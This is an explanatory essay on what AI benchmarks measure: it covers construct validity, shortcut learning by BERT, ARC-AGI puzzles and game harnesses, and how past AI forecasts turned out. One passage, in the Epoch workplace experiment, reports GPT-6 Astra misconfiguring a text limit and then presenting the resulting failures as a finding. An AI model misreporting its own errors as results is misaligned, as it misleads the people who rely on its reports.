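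The museum comparison shows that no test can contain every task, but a test doesn't have to. A poll of 1,000 people can describe a country of 50 million if the pollsters choose them at random. Raji and colleagues' objection to how researchers choose tasks is stronger. Nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks to sample from, and asking fellow researchers what they find interesting is a poor substitute. Adding more tasks chosen the same way would not help much. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for well-defined jobs and study broader abilities by other means, such as analysing a system's errors or removing its parts one at a time.

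### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 and found 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it used and how it scored the answers.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
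| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Defined the ability they were meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Came with some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Reused data from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were of concepts whose meaning experts dispute, such as harmlessness. This figure is approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

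Some faults in benchmarks are easy to miss. Many benchmarks borrow questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers, which language models have struggled with. Scores reported without a margin of error can also mislead. If a model gets half of 120 questions right, the margin of error is about nine percentage points in either direction, so a rival that scores 55% may be no better.

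Psychologists check construct validity partly through correlations. A test of reasoning should correlate with other tests of reasoning (convergent validity) and less with tests of something else, such as factual knowledge (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 AI benchmarks. Discriminant validity is hard for language-model benchmarks to show, because scores on nearly all of them rise together. If a reasoning test correlates at 0.7 with both other reasoning tests and history tests, its correlation with the reasoning tests gives little reason to think it measures reasoning in particular. Different checks can also conflict. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that checking how scores group together and checking what they predict gave conflicting results for benchmarks of economically useful work.

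### Right answers without the question

A shortcut is a regularity in a test that lets a system score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. One way to look for shortcuts is to delete enough of every question that nobody could work out the answer, and then train a classifier on what is left. If this partial-input baseline beats chance, the remaining text contains clues to the answer that shouldn't be there.

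Researchers first used the method widely on natural language inference, where a system decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the first sentence might be "A man is playing a guitar" and the second "Nobody is making music". People who write contradictions for such datasets tend to use words like "nobody", so a classifier can often guess "contradiction" from the second sentence alone. In 2018 Adam Poliak and colleagues trained classifiers on only the second sentence, and these often beat chance.

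*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) traces the effect of a shortcut on a headline score. Each question in the test gives a claim, such as "Google is not a harmful monopoly", and a reason, such as "People can choose not to use Google". The system has to pick which of two assumptions connects them, so guessing gets 50%. In this example, the correct assumption is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the alternative is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

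BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, scored 77% in the best of 20 training runs, compared with an average of 80% for people without training. But when Niven and Kao deleted the claim and the reason, leaving only the two assumptions, BERT's best score was still 71%, even though the questions no longer contained an argument. Since chance is 50%, this baseline has a strength of (71 − 50)/(77 − 50), or 0.78, relative to the full system.

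The most useful clue was the word "not". It appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64% of the questions, and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. A rule that picks it and guesses on the rest would score:

0.64 × 61% + 0.36 × 50% = 57%

BERT did better by combining many such clues. Niven and Kao removed these clues by adding a copy of each question with the claim reversed, which made the other assumption correct. "Not" then appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT averaged 50% on the balanced test, and its best run reached 53%.

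Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments, which seems right for the networks they trained. The balanced test justifies this conclusion, because the 71% on its own shows only that a shortcut existed, not that BERT relied on it when it had the whole question. The result is much weaker evidence about transformers in general. BERT had only 1,210 training questions, from which it is far easier to learn to look for "not" than to learn what a monopoly is, and Niven and Kao noted that it exploited subtler clues than simpler networks did. They also found that balancing has limits. When they trained BERT on the reversed questions as well, it beat chance again by using combinations of words in the claims and assumptions.

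### ARC-AGI, a test designed against preparation

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure general ability and avoid these problems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he used "general intelligence" to mean an extreme form of generalisation, which familiar tasks can't test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle has two or more pairs of coloured grids, usually three, with an input and the correct output in each pair. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, and gets two attempts. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell is one of ten colours.

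In a simple puzzle, the first input might contain three blue shapes on a black background, and the output might show the same shapes with the largest one turned red. A second pair might show five shapes, again with the largest turned red. Given a new grid with four shapes, most people would know at once to turn the largest one red. The rule is different in every puzzle, but no puzzle requires language or more than a young child's knowledge of objects, shapes and counting. Official scores come from hidden puzzles. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%.

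ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, includes only puzzles that at least two ordinary people had solved, out of the two to ten who tried each one. People can therefore solve every puzzle in it collectively, but a typical person could still solve only 60% of them.

One simple method is to search for the rule by brute force. A programmer writes a set of basic operations, such as "rotate the grid", "keep the largest shape" and "recolour", and the computer tries every chain of them until one reproduces all the example outputs. A set of 100 operations gives 100 million chains of four. A program of this kind won the first ARC competition in 2020 by solving about 20% of the hidden puzzles. The program had no general ability, but its programmer had understood what sort of rules to expect.

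Later programs used language models to propose the chains. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists one that scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 for about $2.56 per puzzle, and another, built on the language model Grok-4, that scored 79.6%. The same two scored 26.0% and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Seven million parameters

Very small networks produced the most surprising results. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and 7 million parameters. It starts with a poor answer and a set of internal notes. The network updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, scored 4.9%.

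Its predecessor used two networks running at different speeds, a design its creators justified by comparison with the brain. A separate analysis found that repeated rounds of revision raised the predecessor's accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two-speed design contributed only about three percentage points. Jolicoeur-Martineau's model dropped the two-speed design and scored higher.

Others got similar results even more cheaply. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half, and it solved 44% of the public test puzzles. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, has only 76,000 parameters, about half as many as George thought chess required. Without training on any other puzzle, it spends about 20 minutes on each one searching for the shortest description of the examples. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1, which is good evidence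 that a preference for simplicity helps a lot on such puzzles.

None of these networks can write a sentence. The Tiny Recursive Model also did well on hard Sudokus and mazes, but like GPT-2's poems, tunes and chess, those results show the versatility of a design rather than of any single trained network. Vakde's transformer is even narrower in one respect, because it learns a separate label for each puzzle by training on that puzzle's examples, so a new puzzle requires more training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) studies a similar feature of Jolicoeur-Martineau's network. Vakde also points out that the public training puzzles contain every concept needed in the test puzzles, so the rules in the test are new combinations of familiar concepts.

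How much this should lower our opinion of ARC-AGI depends on which system's score we are interpreting. Suppose engineers train a system on ARC puzzles and it scores 45% on the first version. The tiny networks show that a system without general ability can easily do this, so we might put the probability of such a score at 0.7 for a system without general ability and 0.8 for one with it. The likelihood ratio is then 1.14, and a 10% estimate that the system has general ability rises to 11%.

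Now suppose that a system that has never encountered the format gets the same score from the examples in each puzzle. If we put the probability of this at 0.2 for a system without general ability and 0.8 for a system with it, the ratio is 4 and the estimate rises from 10% to 31%. The Tiny Recursive Model is a poor guide to the first probability, because it learned from ARC puzzles. CompressARC learned nothing from other puzzles, so its score is a reason not to set that probability much lower than 0.2, although its designers had chosen an architecture suited to coloured grids.

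The size of the score also matters. Almost nobody gets an ARC puzzle right by guessing, so the trivial predictor scores about zero. On ARC-AGI-2, the tiny network's strength as a baseline for Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore 8/4.9, or 1.6. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the winner of that year's competition had scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles. Against that system, the same tiny network has a strength of 0.09. A larger network trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, reached 35.69% on the public ranking for ARC-AGI-2. Anyone who dismissed language models' ability at these puzzles in 2025 because a tiny network could match it would have had to reconsider a year later.

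### What a hidden test set can't prevent

The 2026 winners prepared thoroughly for the competition, as did the 2025 winners, who trained their system on many artificial puzzles. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a 2026 entry that scored 87.22 on the public ranking using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model. Several copies of the model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another copy revises their answers. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single decisive component.

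Such a score is weak evidence that the entry has general ability, because people put so much work into fitting it to the format. It is better evidence that broad pretraining helps. The entries that scored above 85% faced far more competition from specialists than GPT-2 did at chess, yet the best network known to have been trained from scratch scored less than half as high as the winner. The comparison is rough, since the two scores come from different sets of puzzles and the systems differ enormously in size.

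Contamination is overlap between a test and a system's training data. In the simplest case, the data include the questions and answers. If a model has memorised a fifth of a test and can solve half of the rest, it scores 60%, although it would score about 50% on comparable questions it hadn't seen. ARC-AGI's designers guard against this by never releasing one set of puzzles and testing commercial models on another, semi-private set. The semi-private puzzles have to pass through the companies' computers, so they could leak.

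Hundreds of ARC puzzles are public, so AI companies can learn the format even though the test answers are secret. In 2025, four leading companies reported ARC-AGI scores when they released models, which gave them a reason to train on similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues believe this has produced a new form of contamination. They think current models reason well in areas that their training data cover and where a computer can check the answers, and that ARC puzzles have become such an area. They see this as real progress, because the models still have to solve puzzles they haven't seen, but they think human reasoning depends much less on knowledge of the subject.

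### Unfamiliar games, and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number that people needed on their first attempt.

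Scores rose from almost zero to near the maximum within months. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported the first figures below in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and the September figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The July figure is from Zeng and colleagues, and the December figures are from Faisal.

| 2026 | Model | Official basic set-up at the time | Set-up with the provider's memory features |
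|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | not reported |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The last two columns differ only in the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In the basic set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the provider's features, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses the record when it grows too long. Using these features raised GPT-6 Astra's best score by 37 percentage points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 in July.

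The low scores earlier in the year were weaker evidence against these models than they seemed, because the models lost most of their reasoning after every move. A person who did the same would also play badly. ARC Prize argues that the basic set-up supplies everything needed to solve the games, and that a future general system should be able to manage with it. That is a reasonable demand, but it means the test also measures note-taking. The other column is more relevant for judging a model as people use it, because the memory features are not specific to these games.

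Some harnesses are built specifically for the games. Zeng and colleagues' software has a language model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. They report 98.98% on the public games using two Claude models. They used the second model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the average even when the second model is no better than the first. People can also build their own understanding of the games into a harness, and the score then partly measures that understanding. For this reason, ARC-AGI-3's designers exclude such systems from the official ranking as far as they can.

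GPT-6 Astra's result is stronger evidence of breadth than any of the tiny networks' results. Using the provider's features, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. The designers calculated that median only from people who finished the level. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect, and each has a definite goal.

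### How tests come to be chosen

A score also depends on how the test's tasks were chosen. GLUE excluded tasks on which systems already did well, and ARC-AGI is built from problems meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Choosing tasks this way makes systems look less capable than they are on average, because it leaves out what they can already do. It also makes later progress look more general than it is. If researchers pick the ten tasks on which current models do worst, and developers then work on those ten, scores will rise steeply whether or not the models have improved at anything else.

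The need for easy grading, by contrast, tends to make a model's average score overstate its ability at work that nobody can grade automatically. Most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed grade at least some answers by comparing them with a stored one. This is quick and consistent, but it doesn't work for a business plan. The same automatic check can serve as a reward in training, so the tasks that are easiest to grade are also the easiest to train for. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), for example, neither of the models at the top of Epoch AI's index met the standard expected of an employee.

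Popular tests also influence the systems researchers build. Raji and colleagues cite a historian's argument that chess led AI researchers in the 1960s to concentrate on game-tree search and give other problems less attention. Tests with very large training sets favour methods that can use a lot of data and computing power. A method may therefore lead a benchmark partly because researchers developed it on that benchmark.

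Even with honest tests, the ranking of methods can depend on which ones a researcher includes. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, showed that changing the tasks in several common collections could considerably change how methods compared. A small example shows how:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | History | Law | Average of all four | Average without law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
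| A | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 65 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 75 | 75 | 67.5 | 65 |

The choice of tests can change which model ranks higher. Model B may have a higher average than model A over four tests, but a lower one if the researcher leaves out the law test. GLUE's nine tasks came from 30 proposals, which allow more than 14 million different sets of nine. The choice matters less when one system is better at nearly everything, as a new language model often is compared with one from two years earlier. It matters most when two systems perform about equally well, and when a test covers only one kind of task.

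An average can also hide what the individual scores mean. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. Adding 10 points to either score would raise the average by the same amount, though only one of the improvements might matter.

### Why some tests still carry information

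Benchmark scores can still be informative. Niven and Kao's balanced questions are also a benchmark, and they revealed more about BERT than the original did. A test is useful evidence about general ability to the extent that systems without that ability fail it. Researchers can check much of this in advance by running partial-input baselines, simple programs and small specialised networks, and discarding the questions these solve. They can also write new questions after a model's training has finished and keep them private.

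Variety helps only if the tasks differ in what they require. Success on a thousand puzzles built from the same few concepts is close to one result repeated, as the success of small networks on ARC-AGI-1 suggests. The tasks should also resemble a larger set that the researchers describe, so that others can judge what was left out. Comparisons with people should give both sides the same information and number of attempts, and allow for any memory or tools that one side lacks.

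On these criteria, ARC-AGI-3 was a better test of generality than most. Each game has its own rules, people worked them out without instructions, and the score measures how much experience a system needs, which is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence. Its weakness is that every game uses the same grid and the same kind of action, so developers can train on similar games even if they never see the hidden ones.

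Tests like these become less useful as they age. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% within two years, and the designers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. The most informative scores are the first ones from models finished before the test's format was public. On ARC-AGI-3 those scores were close to zero, and all the high scores came from models released after March 2026. Without knowing what those models trained on, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better learning of unfamiliar games and how much came from the games being more familiar.

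## Forecasts made from narrow results, and how they turned out

Anyone who treats a narrow result as a step towards general intelligence, or dismisses it, is making a prediction. Enough time has passed to check some of these predictions, starting with an argument about Go.

### AlphaGo Zero and the 2017 exchange

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero that learned Go purely by playing against itself and was better than any human after three days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about whether a single AI system could quickly outgrow the rest of the world put together, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the program as evidence for his side:

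1. Hanson, as Yudkowsky understood him, thinks an AI system's basic design matters much less than accumulated knowledge of each subject and specialised components from many companies.
2. A program without that knowledge should then do badly. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge that people had built up over centuries, yet it was the strongest version so far.
3. A single laboratory should also struggle to get far ahead of everyone else. DeepMind did so with a simpler program than before.
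4. Progress should be slow. Within two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human, although none of them was redesigning itself.
5. AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI. But if even general AI were bound to improve slowly and one subject at a time, a program without generality should not have improved like this.

Hanson replied that the dispute was about abilities as broad as the world economy. Computer scientists already had simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was another such tool. Most useful software combines many of these tools in complicated ways. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he accepted that a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference to a product, but said most value comes from many small ones.

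How much a narrow result matters depends on how many separate abilities general intelligence needs. If it needs 1,000 and researchers have 50, a 51st makes little difference, but if it needs 52, a 51st leaves only one to find. AlphaGo Zero was about equally likely to succeed in either case, so its success was little evidence of how many it needs.

Go also has exact rules, which let a program practise very quickly. Yudkowsky replied that people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn the game well. That is a fair point about speed, but it doesn't apply to tasks where practice is slow. At one trial a day, which would be quick for testing a drug, matching the 44 million games of chess that AlphaZero played against itself would take about 120,000 years.

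How strongly the Go results should have moved anyone also depends on how surprising they were, and memory is a poor guide to that. Yudkowsky later recalled that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo, the program's predecessor, a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A reader checked two public forecasting sites and found 65% and 64% just before the match. Suppose someone gave Yudkowsky's view a probability of 10%, and that view made a win 90% likely. By Bayes' rule:

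new estimate = 10% × 90% / overall probability of a win

With an overall probability of 20%, the estimate rises to 45%. With 65%, it rises only to 14%.

One of Hanson's readers said they would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI systems kept becoming more capable for a long time without becoming more complicated. Much of this has since happened with language models, which improved in large part because developers trained bigger versions of a similar network on more text. Yudkowsky later wrote that events had gone further in his direction than he had argued, and that he had not expected systems to get so far without improving themselves. Hanson had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks far too slow.

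Hanson's forecast has held up better so far on whether one team would leave the others behind. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra was ahead on mathematics and Fable on software engineering. Companies also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which fits Hanson's emphasis on detailed knowledge of each field.

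### From performance to competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in a 2017 essay that when people see an AI system perform a task, they wrongly assume it has the broader competence of a person who can do the same task. Someone who can tell that a photograph shows people throwing a frisbee can usually also say roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether it is edible. A program that produces the same caption may be unable to answer either question.

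In a 2021 paper, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticised the assumption that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any progress on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence. She borrowed a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, in which the first monkey to climb a tree claims to be on the way to the moon. She listed systems that people had called a first step towards general intelligence, including Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, and OpenAI's GPT-3.

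The warning that some first steps lead nowhere was right about Deep Blue and Watson, but GPT-3 was a step towards the far more general models of 2026. All three had impressive results, so the warning alone was not enough to tell them apart. It would have helped more to ask what the same trained system could do outside its best-known task. GPT-3 could attempt translation, arithmetic and programming, while Deep Blue could only play chess.

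Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists is an example of the mistake Brooks had in mind. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists this as a miss, and *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has admitted the error.

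Hinton had good reason to expect networks to become better at finding signs of disease in scans. His mistake was to infer that they could therefore do a radiologist's whole job. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss the findings with other doctors and carry out procedures. Suppose they spend 40% of their time looking at images, and AI lets them do that twice as fast. Each patient then takes 20% less of a radiologist's time, and a hospital that scans 25% more patients needs as many radiologists as before.

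### The dismissal of GPT-2 in hindsight

George was mostly right about chess. Much smaller networks can play far better than GPT-2 did, and specialised programs that need little compute still beat general models.

He was wrong about which design was promising. He thought quick architecture search, or additions to a standard image network, deserved at least as much attention as GPT-2, and he counted GPT-2's size against it. Scaled-up transformers became the basis of today's general models, and architecture search has produced no comparable system. His mistake was to infer poor prospects elsewhere from slow learning at chess.

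He gave no probabilities or dates, so it is hard to score him more precisely. He was also right that nobody had compared GPT-2's potential with that of the alternatives. *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* contains no forecast either.

The people who were impressed by GPT-2's chess don't deserve much credit for the outcome. By January 2020, DeepMind's MuZero had learned to play chess, Go, shogi and dozens of Atari video games very well. Anyone who ranked designs by their success across different games would have put MuZero well above GPT-2. But general models came from text prediction, though their developers later added reinforcement learning.

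Better evidence of GPT-2's generality was already available. In 2019 OpenAI had reported that the original model could summarise articles and answer questions, though poorly, without separate training for either. A single trained network did both, whereas the poems, tunes and chess came from more than one.

George's criterion was training time on a simple task. The nearest later evidence is about the cost of running models instead. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks at different dates. That cost fell about 13-fold a year overall and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on graduate-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

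If costs fall 13-fold a year, a method that costs 1,000 times as much as its rival will reach the rival's present cost in about 2.7 years. Comparing costs at one moment is therefore a poor way to predict which method will be affordable later. However, the cost of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time, and some of the fall may come from companies selling at a loss.

These figures don't directly test George's criterion, because a model can be cheap to run after expensive training. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. On training time alone, today's general models would look worse than GPT-2. Companies pay for the training because one model can then do many jobs, and a measure based on a single simple task leaves that out.

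### Eighteen months of scored forecasts

More recent forecasts are numerical. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI, compared 18 months of progress with predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

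| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with known answers) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
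| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were well above average in accuracy, so most people missed by more. The third measure defines a task's length as the time a person needs to do it.

Todd blames part of the error on how people interpret percentages. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% in a year might expect 10% three years later, but if the score keeps doubling every year, it will reach 32%. Todd also expected progress to slow towards its pre-2024 rate, but it did not.

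People who dismissed the trend as hype therefore predicted badly. But most of these questions were about benchmark scores, which forecasters can predict if progress is regular, even if the benchmark doesn't measure general intelligence. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right.

The grades for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI improves extremely fast, depend heavily on this difference. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Revenue was higher than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

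Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the scenario implied that models could complete tasks more than 110 times as long as the companies' data showed. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Some of the gap may come from staff giving models harder work as they improve. Even so, a forecast that is roughly right about benchmarks can be off by a factor of 100 on the work those benchmarks are supposed to represent.

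### Mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November with AI's help.

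Todd had given a Millennium problem a 7% chance of falling by December 2027. A common way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not

On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible), Todd's forecast scores 0.86. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One reason Todd gives for the error is that he expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new insight. The narrow benchmark turned out to be better evidence about research mathematics than he had thought.

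It is debatable how narrow a task like proving the Riemann hypothesis is. The statement to prove is fixed, and a proof is either valid or not, so the scoring is as definite as in chess. But a proof can draw on any branch of mathematics and may need concepts that nobody has defined yet, whereas a chess player chooses from a short list of moves.

No simple baseline comes close to finding the proof, either. Listing every string of symbols in order of length and checking whether each is a proof is impractical, because 50 symbols can form about 10¹⁷⁰ strings that are 100 symbols long. Mathematicians had also been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859. The proof is therefore much stronger evidence than a win at chess, which a program can achieve with little more than search and hand-written scoring.

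The history of chess is still a reason for caution, since people once thought chess could not be won that way. Machines have the same advantage in formal mathematics as in Go, because a computer can check a proof and use the result as a reward in training. The proofs are therefore very good evidence that current methods can produce reasoning beyond the best human work on tasks with such a check, but weaker evidence about tasks without one.

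Some of the evidence comes from a single trained model working in several fields. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. Before its release, the model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and designed three working electronic devices. Anthropic chose these examples, so they show the model at its best.

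### Open-ended work

A fairer sample would include ordinary paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects from 23 kinds of work and counted how often an AI agent's result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5 met it on 1.7%, although it had scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist for general intelligence. Scores on separate tests were a poor guide to whether a model could finish a whole project.

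By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. The 2.5% score from 13 months earlier therefore did not show that benchmark progress was meaningless. The newest model still fails at most of the projects, even though AI can now prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) examined this kind of failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave models regular tasks from their workplace, Epoch AI, and graded the work by the standards they apply to staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and a person would have had to revise or reject their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a finding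 about the models it was testing.

The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that required judgement. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, so the average understates how much of the work AI can do.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, got similar results in November. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, models kept improving exponentially at tasks that a computer can check. But when METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its researchers judged none of the designs useful.

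Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. In their trial, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but doubt that results on checkable tasks show how close it is to doing open-ended research.

Todd, in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026), argues that AI can be worse at tasks that are hard to check and still be improving at them. On a test of judging arguments in philosophy and AI safety, models would match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued. On a set of realistic legal tasks, OpenAI's best score rose from zero in March 2026 to about 16% in November. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks, though he accepts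 that its research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

Whether the gap is growing depends partly on the scale. FrontierMath scores rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, and the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% over a slightly longer period. In percentage points, the gap between them widened from 37.5 to 52.7. But a score near 100% has little room left to rise, so it may be fairer to compare the odds of success:

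odds = score / (100 − score)

By this measure, the odds rose about 24-fold in mathematics and 27-fold in freelance work, so the gap narrowed slightly. The same numbers can therefore support either side. Either way, the freelance score is still below half.

AI has had smaller effects on finished products than on single tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that it raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. This may simply be because writing code is only part of the work. If coding took 36% of the time needed for a release and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, a release would take 77% as long, and a team could produce 30% more of them.

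People and organisations may limit software releases more than the models do, because someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it. A surge in code and modest growth in releases are therefore both weak evidence about whether AI has general ability.

These results also explain why people can disagree about whether general AI has arrived. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines general AI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there. The definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, so, as Mollick notes, it excludes most jobs.

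### Which forecasts people remember

How accurate the forecasts look depends on who chooses them. AI Forecast Ledger grades the "loudest" public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five of its 12, and the only one that had come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Hinton's forecast and the predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

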